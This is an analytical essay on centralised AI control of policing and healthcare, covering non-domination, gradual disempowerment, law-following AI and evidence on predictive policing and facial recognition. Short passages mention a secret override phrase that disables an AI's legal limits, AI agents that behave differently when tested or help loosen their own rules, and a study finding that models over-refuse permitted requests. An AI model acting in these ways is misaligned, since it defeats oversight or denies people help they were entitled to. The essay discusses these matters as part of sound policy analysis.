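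Role reversal has little bearing on medicine. Patients mostly want a surgeon with skill, and a man can be an excellent obstetrician.

### Prediction and the rule of law

Tafani makes the most sweeping objection in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, arguing that the state should ban systems that predict what individuals will do and treat them accordingly. She argues that these systems conflict with equality before the law, under which the same act has the same legal consequences for everyone. A predictive system may treat two people differently for the same act because it has put them in different groups, based on labels unrelated to the case. She also argues that people must be able to foresee how the state will respond to what they do. If any correlation in the data can make someone a suspect, nobody knows what to avoid. Finally, she thinks that predicting people's behaviour the way we predict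 when milk will go off treats them as things, incapable of self-determination.

Tafani relies partly on the claim that these systems "simply do not work". This is too strong as a general statement, since the program in the New York bail study identified defendants who were likely to miss court. But she also holds that no change of design can remove the systems' political defects, and that claim has to be judged separately.

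Applied consistently, a ban based on her equality argument would also cover judges' own predictions, which she may not want. Judges at bail hearings already treat people charged with the same offence differently because of what they expect them to do. The argument is more convincing about punishment for past acts, where a longer sentence for belonging to a high-risk group is plainly unequal. Whether her complaint about foresight holds depends on how the system is designed. A defendant can learn more about his prospects from a published table of five factors than from the name of his judge, but he can learn almost nothing from a model with thousands of variables that its operator keeps retraining.

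The question of self-determination is harder to settle. Even if 40 in 100 defendants are forecast to miss court, each of them can still choose to attend. Jailing a man because of that forecast comes closer to denying that he has this choice, since he can no longer prove the forecast wrong by turning up. Forecasting a heart attack raises no such problem if the patient remains free to refuse treatment.

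Tafani also warns that when officials may use any personal data for any decision, the boundaries between law and health, religion or money collapse, and people's rights come to depend on their circumstances instead of their citizenship. In a combined police and health system, a woman's prescription for antidepressants might raise her score when the police choose whom to stop. Better accuracy would not remove Tafani's objection, because the prescription might really predict something. A law could forbid police software to use prescription data, but the state would then give up some of what Ellison hoped to gain by unifying its data.

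### The case for a better machine

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) is the fullest reply to arguments of this kind. European data protection law already contains a limited right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and Huq asks what could justify a general right. He considers four grounds and finds that none of them justifies it.

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. Machines can often predict better than people, though, and where they do worse the state may be able to improve them.
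- The person affected has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons. But a claimant whose form a tired clerk rejects in two minutes gets neither.
- Machines may fail to reason or to consider the individual. People also generalise, and they can't always say how they reached a decision.
- Automation may have harmful effects on the rest of society, for example by shifting power to whoever runs the tools. An official who signs off each result would do little to shift it back.

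Huq also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it appears. Humans choose what a program predicts and which records it learns from, so the dispute is largely about when people are involved.

Insisting on human decisions can do harm. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city returned to human decisions, and crews found defective pipes far less often. Huq also gives an example of human judgement helping. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.

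Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Researchers who examined nearly 100 million American traffic stops reported in 2020 that black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race. In medicine, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues found in 2016 that about half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors endorsed false beliefs about black people's bodies, such as thicker skin. Those who did tended to rate a black patient's pain as lower and recommended less suitable treatment. Software trained on such decisions can copy the prejudice, but an auditor can run the same case through it twice, changing only the patient's race, which is impossible with a doctor who knows she is being tested.

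Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. Calibration alone protects very little. If 20 per cent of defendants miss court, a program that gives every defendant a 20 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated but useless. Huq uses the term more broadly to include due process, privacy and equality, and most of the protection would have to come from these. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his aim as better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public may in time call for decisions by AI.

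Huq is wary of relying on individual appeals. In his 2021 Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. If software gets 100 of 1,000 grades wrong, and appeals correct 15 that were too low but raise 30 that were right, the number of errors grows to 115. Huq would therefore have reviewers examine how the whole system performs. Such a review would not help a pupil wrongly graded by a generally good system. A state could instead pay for appeals by pupils whose parents can't afford them, which would correct more of the real errors and let every pupil be heard.

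Huq himself sets limits that exclude much of what a centralised system would do. He confines machine decisions to high-volume work with enough past data, such as bail and welfare claims. He would not let machines decide where there is no suitable outcome to predict, or where the decision calls for ethical judgement. In the cancer example, software could supply the survival figures, which both women need and neither disputes, but it could not choose between the treatments, because that choice depends on how much each woman would mind having numb fingers.

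The women can make that choice themselves, but the police can't let a suspect decide whether to face charges. Someone else has to decide, and that person may be prejudiced. One compromise would allow officers and judges to be more lenient than the software recommends but never harsher. The results could still be unequal. If the software flagged 100 teenagers in each of two districts, and constables let off 50 in the rich district and 10 in the poor one, 50 would face charges in the rich district and 90 in the poor one, even though no constable had been harsher than the software recommended. If constables had to record their reasons, as Custers suggests, their supervisors could at least see the pattern.

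## The case against concentrating power over enforcement and care

Supervisors can check a constable who records his reasons, but whoever sets the objective for a whole system is harder to check. An office that controlled both the police and the hospitals could have a resident arrested and withhold her treatment. Some critics object to this power even if nobody misuses it and the system decides every case well.

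### A controller who never abuses the power

The objection rests on non-domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's condition for domination, that one party can interfere with another "with impunity" as well as at will.

A woman who needs dialysis three times a week might publish a newsletter criticising the government. The controller of a combined policing and healthcare system could cancel her appointments or send the police to search her flat, and no court or election could prevent it. Even if the controller is kind and her treatment is always on time, she is not free by Pettit's definition, because she can publish only for as long as the controller lets her. Hamilton quotes Pettit's remark that freedom requires open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door".

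Abuse of power over treatment can be harder to detect than abuse of power over arrest, because a cancelled appointment can look like an ordinary shortage, while an arrest has a date and an officer who made it. A patient who depends on dialysis also can't wait for a dispute over cancelled treatment to end, since most such patients die within weeks of stopping.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) gives an example from a prison, where one authority already controls both force and medicine. A prisoner needs a daily dose to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under American civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because software is not a "person" under the statute,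 the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state is immune in this example. A legislature could close that gap by letting prisoners sue the state, but until it did, the AI warden could act with impunity in Pettit's sense.

Philosophers who defend non-interference, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the kind controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of punishing the woman over the newsletter, she has lost very little freedom. But the chance depends on who holds the office. Over ten years, it is about 1 per cent under this controller and about 89 per cent under a successor with a 1 in 5 chance each year, even if the software is unchanged. Nobody knows who will later run a system meant to last decades, so the two views of freedom lead to similar warnings about it.

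Non-domination can also count in favour of automation. Hamilton discusses a 2022 article by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that software has no will of its own and removes officials' discretion and moods. The man with the beer in the park is at the mercy of whichever constable walks past, and a published rule that software applied to everyone would free him from that. But Sparks and Jayaram require that citizens have equal influence over the people who run the software, so that it does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". A system run by a single controller whom nobody can remove fails that condition, however impartial the software is.

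### Why states have needed their people

People influence a state visibly through elections and courts, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the state's dependence on them, though less visible, may matter more. States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, so rulers, even dictators, have had to keep enough of the population healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work instead, the state loses a reason to care what people want, even if the laws stay the same.

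Suppose workers' taxes supply 80 per cent of a state's revenue. If a quarter of workers stop paying in protest, the state loses 20 per cent of its income and has to negotiate. If AI companies come to supply most of the revenue and workers only 8 per cent, the same protest costs the state 2 per cent of its income, and it can ignore the protesters.

Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. The pattern is suggestive, but scholars dispute how much oil itself is to blame. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. A country with strong institutions might likewise stay free after automation.

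Russian landowners needed their serfs' labour for centuries, yet the serfs had very little influence, which is a harder objection to the idea that being needed gives people power. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse together. The forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* partly answers this objection by treating the period since industrialisation as unusual. Factories brought large numbers of workers together in cities, where they could form unions and strike, and governments came to depend on mass taxation and mass armies. If this is right, popular influence is fairly recent and depends on conditions that could end.

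Automating the police and hospitals would remove only part of the state's dependence on its citizens. The state would need fewer officers and clinicians, but it would still need taxpayers until AI had also taken over much of the economy. If that happened, the government would lose its selfish reason to keep workers healthy, and would pay for their treatment only out of goodwill or because voters insisted.

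None of this requires anyone to act maliciously. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states do, and because software is cheaper than officials and doesn't take bribes or build a following of its own. At first the results might look excellent, with less crime and better services. Meanwhile, the same security system could predict protests and stop them before they began, depriving people of their last resort against a bad government. Kulveit and colleagues offer a mechanism and historical parallels, not measurements, and admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

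### Officials who refuse

Police officers and soldiers can restrain a ruler much more quickly than taxpayers can. As O'Keefe and colleagues note, an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs officers and soldiers to cooperate, and they may refuse.

In December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, describes how staff and politicians barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. The soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pulled it free and pointed it at her, but he backed down after she asked whether he was ashamed of himself. Lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. Most of the soldiers showed restraint rather than openly disobeying, but one colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that he had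 been ordered to bring lawmakers out and had instead told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. Yoon denied giving such an order.

Clinicians have refused too. Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution at Nuremberg, wrote in 1949 that Dutch doctors under German occupation gave up their licences rather than accept a role in Nazi medical policy. By his account, the occupiers sent 100 of them to concentration camps, and the others kept seeing patients in secret.

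Tokson expects automation to weaken this check because machines will obey without hesitation and a commander will need far fewer people. The number of people matters most for leaks. If 1,000 officers know of an unlawful order, and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 86 per cent. If ten technicians run the system instead, the chance is about 2 per cent. According to the forum post, even an autonomous army would need people for supplies and maintenance. Those people could refuse, but a ruler could choose ten loyal technicians much more easily than 1,000 loyal officers.

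The obvious reply is that human police have often served tyrannies willingly, and that conscience alone has been a poor safeguard. In July 1942 a German police battalion received orders to kill Jews in the Polish town of Józefów. Its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to do it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at first, and the battalion shot at least 1,500 people that day. Doctors also ran the German programme that killed disabled patients.

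Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the difference between Seoul and Józefów. A government can do only so much harm to the population from which it recruits its forces, because those forces may turn on it. The Korean soldiers faced their own country's politicians, while the German policemen were killing people whom their state had taught them to despise. Refusal therefore protects a majority better than it protects a hated minority.

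This makes the check unreliable, but losing it could still do harm. The reply supports automation only if the software would answer to better people than the police did. A dozen policemen stepped aside at Józefów, whereas obedient machines under the same rulers would all have carried out the order.

### Six systems in six countries

Some of the technology for centralised AI control is already in use, in democracies as well as dictatorships. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems using public sources such as audits, procurement notices and investigative reports. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, and looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier.

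| System | Country | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding people on police watchlists |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing in Xinjiang |
| Sfera | Russia | Face-scan payment on the Moscow metro |

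The Xinjiang platform comes closest to joining policing with healthcare. It combines medical records with biometric, location and utility data about Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and helps officials decide whom to detain. A state can do great harm with pooled records even without sophisticated AI. Sania and colleagues report that the platform's cameras are advanced but that fairly simple rules, not machine learning, determine the detentions.

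Sfera, Moscow's facial recognition system, shows how a convenience can become a means of control. The city introduced it so that passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and some former protesters said officers arrested them pre-emptively before public holidays.

The Israeli military's use of Lavender, its targeting software, is evidence against relying on people to refuse what software recommends. The military said analysts checked each target against international law. According to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each check, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The analysts had the authority to reject the software's suggestions, but they also had performance standards to meet.

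Sania and colleagues expected the harmful features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but they found no clear division. Six cases are too few to settle the question. They also looked only for features that assist authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work, so the comparison cannot show how well democratic safeguards perform. It also does not measure harm, which is far greater in Xinjiang than any the British vans have caused. SlimmeCheck suggests that restraints can work, since city officials shut it down after audits found bias. It was also the system the public knew most about.

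### Choosing which laws to enforce

In all six cases, people still decide what the system is for. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI agents that would have much more discretion and could choose which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. These are future systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and Kolt doesn't predict when they will arrive.

Pervasive surveillance would produce evidence against nearly everyone, and Tokson warns that under current American law even jaywalking could justify an arrest and a search. A controller could then pursue only critics and truthfully say that each had committed an offence. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, imagine a similar bias among AI tax officials, who audit the president's opponents without recording any decision to do so. Outsiders could still detect the pattern from audit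 records, but only if the controller released them. If critics were 5 per cent of taxpayers and 40 per cent of those audited, someone would have to explain the difference.

Kolt warns that authoritarian governments could use AI agents against dissent, and that the companies that build the agents could direct them to overlook laws that hurt their business. A state that bought its police software from a private firm might therefore share control of policing with that unelected firm. If people lost control of the agents, the agents themselves would decide how to use this power. Kolt also fears that agents that help write laws could loosen the rules that apply to them.

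### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Tokson assumes that machines will do whatever their commanders tell them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI that follows the law instead. Such an AI would be loyal only within the law and would refuse an illegal order, as a good soldier should. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever this helps its master. Programmers once thought they would have to translate every statute into code, but current language models can read laws as written.

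AI agents that reliably obeyed the law could improve on human conscience. Every copy would refuse the order to massacre Jews at Józefów, provided the law forbade it, and none would give in to threats or pressure from colleagues. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress should fund government AI agents only after officials prove that the agents obey the law.

Existing models refuse some attempts to seize power. *PowerBench* (2026) includes a request from a fictional official who wants to take away a citizens' assembly's authority to settle disputed public facts. Of 24 models, 18 refused to help. This is one example, and it concerns advice rather than action, but it shows that people are not the only ones who can refuse. It also shows that the safeguard is weak, because an official who could choose his own model would need only one of the six that did not refuse.

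Testing is also difficult. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn of a hidden override, such as a secret phrase that switches off an AI's legal limits. Kolt adds that AI agents often recognise tests and behave differently during them, and that very capable agents might break the law in ways people can't detect.

A deeper problem is that the law itself may be unjust. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested language models on invented cases in which someone wanted help evading a rule that had no good claim to obedience, for example because it was absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. The study tested assistants talking to ordinary users, not police software, but the result suggests that a system trained to respect rules may uphold them regardless of who made them or whether they are just,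 and that it would have given little help to the New York activists who handed out clean needles.

Letting police software refuse to enforce laws it considered unjust would solve this problem but create another. The system would be choosing which laws to enforce, as in Kolt's warning, and its view of justice would come from the company or government that trained it. A system that follows the law is easier for citizens to predict and for a parliament to correct.

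The proposal depends on the ruler being unable to retrain or replace the software, or to rewrite the law it follows. In the United States, Congress can sometimes withhold money from a president, but in Britain the government normally commands a majority in Parliament, so the same people would often set the conditions and run the police. Courts and statutes might still restrain them (see the section on human review and legal limits).

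### Several systems instead of one

The remaining remedy is to divide the power, much as Bostrom would require several bodies to agree before his surveillance system could operate. Suppose an arrest order needs approval from three AI systems, and each would wrongly approve one unlawful order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one unlawful order in 1,000. But the extra checks cause delay and block some lawful orders. If each system wrongly rejects 5 per cent of lawful orders, about 14 per cent will be blocked.

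Independence between systems is hard to achieve. Kolt expects most legal agents to run on a handful of base models (large general models that companies adapt for particular tasks), which could produce a "legal monoculture". Three systems built on the same model may all make the same mistake, and the failure rate would then return to one in ten. Using separate software also doesn't protect people from a minister who can give orders to all three systems.

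Dividing ownership does not guarantee safety. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and local customers such as businesses and residents' associations own the data they collect. Sania and colleagues found that this divided ownership made the network harder to regulate, because no one party was clearly responsible for misuse. Officers had to state a reason for each search, but many gave reasons too vague to audit. Informal sharing also let federal agents get around state laws. Few of the network's many owners had both the authority and a reason to refuse a request.

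Dividing the system therefore works only if different people control the parts, and if each part can refuse the others and has to answer for its own decisions. The most useful division is between police and medicine. The woman with the newsletter would be much safer if the hospital answered to a separate authority that the police could not command. The hospital could still tell an officer that a man staggering outside a station has diabetes, but if the police asked for more and the hospital refused, they would have to accept the refusal.

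## Whether automated policing reduces crime

Combining police and hospital systems would not be worthwhile if it did not prevent crime. Nobody has tested a combined system, but researchers have tested several tools that a government might use to build one. Four are already in use in some form: software that forecasts where crime will happen, software that scores people, facial recognition cameras, and searches of recorded car journeys.

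### Forecasting places

Software that forecasts places divides a city into small squares and ranks them by how likely a crime is on the next shift. One method comes from the study of earthquakes, which set off aftershocks nearby. Burglary has a similar pattern, because burglars often return to a street where they have just succeeded. For each square the program calculates

expected crimes per day = μ + Σ k × e^(−ωt)

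where μ is the square's usual rate and t is the number of days since a past crime there. Each past crime adds k to the rate, and ω determines how quickly that addition fades. Suppose μ is 0.02, k is 0.03 and the addition halves every week. A square with one burglary today and another a week ago has an expected rate of 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.015 = 0.065 a day, over three times its usual rate. Officers then spend their spare time in the highest-ranked squares.

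George Mohler, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues tested this method in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and published the results in 2015. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received a map from the program or one from a crime analyst. In Los Angeles and in a parallel test in Kent, the program's squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' squares. At the average level of patrolling in Los Angeles, the program's maps were associated with a 7.4 per cent fall in crime, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The 7.4 per cent figure is less certain than the comparison of forecasts, because the draw did not determine how long officers stayed in the squares. Mohler and Brantingham had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software.

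RAND Corporation researchers found no significant benefit from using forecasts of property crime to guide policing in Shreveport, Louisiana. For seven months in 2012, three police districts used the forecasts and three similar districts carried on as usual. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and commanders did not use the forecasts consistently, so a better-run programme might have been more effective.

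In 2021, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues reported a Philadelphia trial that compared different ways for police to use crime forecasts. They randomly divided 20 districts into four groups. The first group ignored the forecasts, the second told its officers about them, the third sent a marked car to the squares where crime was forecast, and the fourth sent an unmarked car. Property crime in the squares fell by about 31 per cent with marked cars, and the other approaches made no useful difference. The fall was not statistically significant, because such small squares have very few crimes in three months, and the researchers doubted that it was large enough to affect crime across a whole district.

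The Philadelphia result suggests that most of the effect on crime comes from the visible presence of a police car. Police were sending cars to high-crime streets long before they had such software, and Anthony Braga and colleagues, who reviewed 65 studies in 2019, found that the practice modestly reduces crime. The software's own contribution is therefore only what it adds to an ordinary map of last year's burglaries, and the Los Angeles trial is the only one that measured this directly.

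The Los Angeles Police Department dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost of the pandemic. A year earlier, the department's inspector general had been unable to establish whether it worked. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. That year The Markup, a news site, reported that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, had matched a reported crime of the predicted type. This is a poor record, but any method that predicts crime in a tiny area during a single shift will usually be wrong, and the report did not show that an analyst would have done better.

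### Scoring people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The first version used arrest records and ranked people higher if others arrested with them had later died in a homicide. Police commanders could visit people on the list to warn them or offer help.

Jessica Saunders and colleagues at RAND compared the 426 people on Chicago's 2013 list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings instead of trying to prevent them. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. Later versions scored almost 400,000 people, and Chicago abandoned the scheme in November 2019.

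Scoring people may still be useful, because the police in the pilot had few instructions about what to do for someone with a high score. A forecast can prevent a shooting only if somebody acts on it. A combined system could offer treatment for addiction or move a threatened man to another town. That would depend on its objective, which may favour arrests because they are easier to count than prevented shootings.

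### What cameras prevent

In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on ordinary CCTV. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The fall was about 37 per cent in car parks, but cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. This makes sense if cameras mainly deter people who plan ahead, since a thief choosing a car is probably more likely to check for cameras than a drunk man starting a fight.

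Live facial recognition checks passing faces against a watchlist. Software converts each face into a set of measurements. If these are close enough to those of a photograph on the list, a nearby officer gets an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

London's police use live facial recognition more than any other British force. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests linked to its use in the year to September 2025. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the cameras produced 214 alerts and contributed to 121 of 636 arrests, about twice as many as the year before, according to Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026).

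An arrest does not necessarily mean that a crime was prevented. Most alerts do not lead to an arrest, partly because watchlists include people who are free but subject to conditions. Police arrested seven of the 86 registered sex offenders identified by the carnival cameras. On five days in Manchester city centre between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, cameras scanned about 114,000 faces, producing 55 alerts and 14 arrests, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

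How many crimes the arrests prevent depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ignoring deterrence, a rough estimate is

crimes prevented = arrests × share jailed × crimes each would commit per year × years of freedom lost

Suppose cameras lead police to arrest 100 people, courts jail 20 of them, and each of those 20 would otherwise have committed five crimes a year. If officers would have found them three months later without the cameras, the cameras prevent 100 × 0.2 × 5 × 0.25 = 25 crimes. If they would have stayed free for two years but spend that time in prison, the cameras prevent 200. Police announce the number of arrests but rarely the other figures. Cameras in Croydon, south London, found a woman who had been missing for more than 20 years after an assault case in 2004. Her arrest matters to her victim and the courts, but it may not have prevented any crimes.

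The same pilot in Croydon is the police's main evidence that the cameras reduce crime. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the police ran 24 operations with cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and a 10.5 per cent fall in local crime compared with the same months a year earlier. Offences against women and girls fell by 21 per cent.

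These figures don't show that the cameras caused the fall, because the announcement includes no comparison area. If crime in a similar town centre without cameras had fallen by 8 per cent, the cameras could account for about 2.5 percentage points at most. Biometric Update reports that, according to the government, knife crime has fallen by 11 per cent since the last general election, and nearly all of the country has no fixed cameras of this kind. The force also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime tends to fall in places chosen after a bad year, even without any intervention.

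The cameras were also off for most of the six months. One arrest every 35 minutes implies that they ran for about 100 hours, a little over 2 per cent of the time. To cut crime by 10.5 per cent around the clock, they would need to have had some lasting effect, such as removing a few very active thieves or deterring offenders even on days when the cameras were off. Both are possible, and a comparison with nearby streets could have tested them. Computer Weekly reported that the force had promised to evaluate the pilot. In June 2026, however, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited Croydon's fall in crime to support putting cameras in the West End, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026).

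London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate on record. Rowley has also credited this partly to facial recognition, alongside detective work and action against organised crime. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* supports this with arrest totals. Some of those arrests may well have prevented a killing, but a city's murder rate changes for many reasons, and arrest totals don't show how much of the fall was due to facial recognition.

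According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, University of Cambridge researchers studied whether live facial recognition affected crime in Essex. The Exposé's *Essex Police Pause Facial Recognition, But Why Was It Rolled Out* (2026) quotes their report as finding similar levels of crime before, during and after deployments, with no statistically significant reduction. The Exposé is unreliable and hostile to the cameras, so the quotation needs to be checked against the report. Even if it is accurate, the cameras may have had an effect too small for the study to detect.

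The best evidence that automated policing reduces crime comes from American cities, where police mostly use facial recognition to identify suspects from recorded images. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities in 2024 and found that adopting the technology was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. But cities choose when to adopt it, and they may be hiring more detectives at the same time, which could also explain the lower rates.

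Between February and July 2026, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations in a facial recognition trial. The 18 deployments cost over £320,000 and led to no arrests from alerts. In Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the former surveillance camera commissioner Fraser Sampson notes that shops succeed with such cameras when offenders stay out, whereas police succeed when they make arrests. The lack of arrests might mean that wanted people saw the signs and stayed away, or that few would have come anyway. Determining which is true would require comparing the number of crimes at these stations with the number at similar ones without the cameras.

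### Searching every journey

Number-plate cameras record the plate, place and time of each passing vehicle. Police have long used them to find specific cars, such as stolen ones. A newer kind of search looks for suspicious patterns in everyone's journeys, without starting from a particular car.

Wilding and Hymas's *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys* describes a British app called "find and profile", which uses AI to search records from more than 12,000 fixed cameras and nearly 1,900 mobile ones for vehicles that may belong to "county lines" gangs, which carry drugs from cities to smaller towns. A car that leaves London every Friday, stops for an hour in a seaside town and drives back might fit the pattern of a gang's vehicle, even if the driver is visiting her father in a care home.

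Journey records contain much more than suspicious trips. Former Pittsburgh detective Kania explains in *From plate hit to case file* that 30 days of camera sightings show roughly where a driver sleeps and works, and which other places the car visits regularly. He recommends running such searches only on plates connected to an active investigation, which would rule out searching everyone's journeys. He also warns that a car with no recorded sightings may still have moved.

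Grace Knowles, a driver from Virginia, seems to have encountered that problem in September 2025. An officer stopped her on her way to Florida and said her travel pattern had raised a flag. He doubted that she had visited New Orleans, because the system had no record of her car there. She showed him a museum leaflet. *Police are using AI to track where you drive*, published by Tom's Guide, takes the story from the American Civil Liberties Union, which had not identified the software.

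Number-plate searches clearly help detectives solve some crimes. No controlled trial appears to have tested whether searching everybody's journeys prevents crime. Drug gangs could respond by changing cars or taking the train.

### Few wanted people in a large crowd

Facial recognition can have the same base-rate problem as the imagined search for 70 plotters, where false alarms far outnumbered correct ones, because wanted people are rare in most crowds. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 are on the watchlist. The software recognises 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in every 5,000 of the others. The police then get 8 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so about 71 per cent of the alerts are wrong, even though the software correctly cleared 99.98 per cent of the people not on the watchlist.

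London's cameras appear to do much better. The Metropolitan Police counted about one false alert for every 300,000 faces in the year to September 2025. At that rate, the same crowd would produce a third of a false alert on average, and about 4 per cent of alerts would be wrong. But the share of alerts that are wrong still depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. At the railway stations, the software made one mistake in half a million faces, but because that was the only alert, 100 per cent of alerts were wrong.

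The rate of false alerts also rises with the length of the watchlist, because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that Essex used and measured one false alert per 57,000 searches with 1,800 images on the list, and one per 5,700 with 18,000. Both results imply that roughly one comparison in 100 million produces a false match. If that rate held for a list of 19 million images, about the size of the police's national store of custody photographs, roughly one passer-by in six would set off a false alert. To prevent this, operators would have to require a closer match, and the software would then miss more of the people on the list. A national system that searched for everybody known to the police would therefore perform much worse than a van with a short list.

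The system already misses many people. It recognised 89 per cent of those on the list in the laboratory's test, but only 50.7 per cent when Essex Police paid actors to walk past the cameras. Nobody knows how many wanted people have walked by unrecognised, because a miss, unlike a false alert, leaves no record.

Of the ten false alerts in London's 2025 report, eight involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on how much of the crowd was black. If half was, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve black people by chance about 5 per cent of the time; if a quarter was, about once in 2,400 times. Over half of London's deployments took place in areas with a higher share of black residents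 than the city as a whole, according to the London Assembly's *New report Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation than it would be for a typical London crowd, but it may still be a poor one.

Journey searches could be wrong far more often. Suppose gangs use 10,000 of a country's 30 million cars, and a travel pattern matches half of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. A search for that pattern would flag 5,000 gang cars and about 30,000 others, so about 86 per cent of the flagged drivers would be innocent. An officer can compare two faces in a few seconds, but has to investigate or stop a driver to find out why they go to the coast every Friday.

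### Wrongful arrests

Police in Britain also use facial recognition after a crime, to search custody photographs for a face from CCTV. In January 2026, officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Software had matched his photograph to footage of the burglar. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reported that police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2 a.m. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin and no beard. He had also offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*.

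The base-rate problem takes a different form in this kind of search. If the burglar's photograph is not in the database, every candidate the software suggests is innocent, and at least one of the roughly 19 million photographs is likely to resemble him. Research for the Home Office also found that the software British forces use had false positive rates, in certain settings, of 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 5.5 per cent for black faces, against 0.04 per cent for white faces. The rate for Asian faces was therefore about 100 times the rate for white faces.

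Thames Valley Police apologised for his distress but maintained that the arrest was lawful. In a statement quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*, the force said the match had provided intelligence and that officers had relied on their "own visual assessment". Officers had therefore checked the match, as police guidance requires, but missed the error. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the software selects pictures for their resemblance to the suspect.

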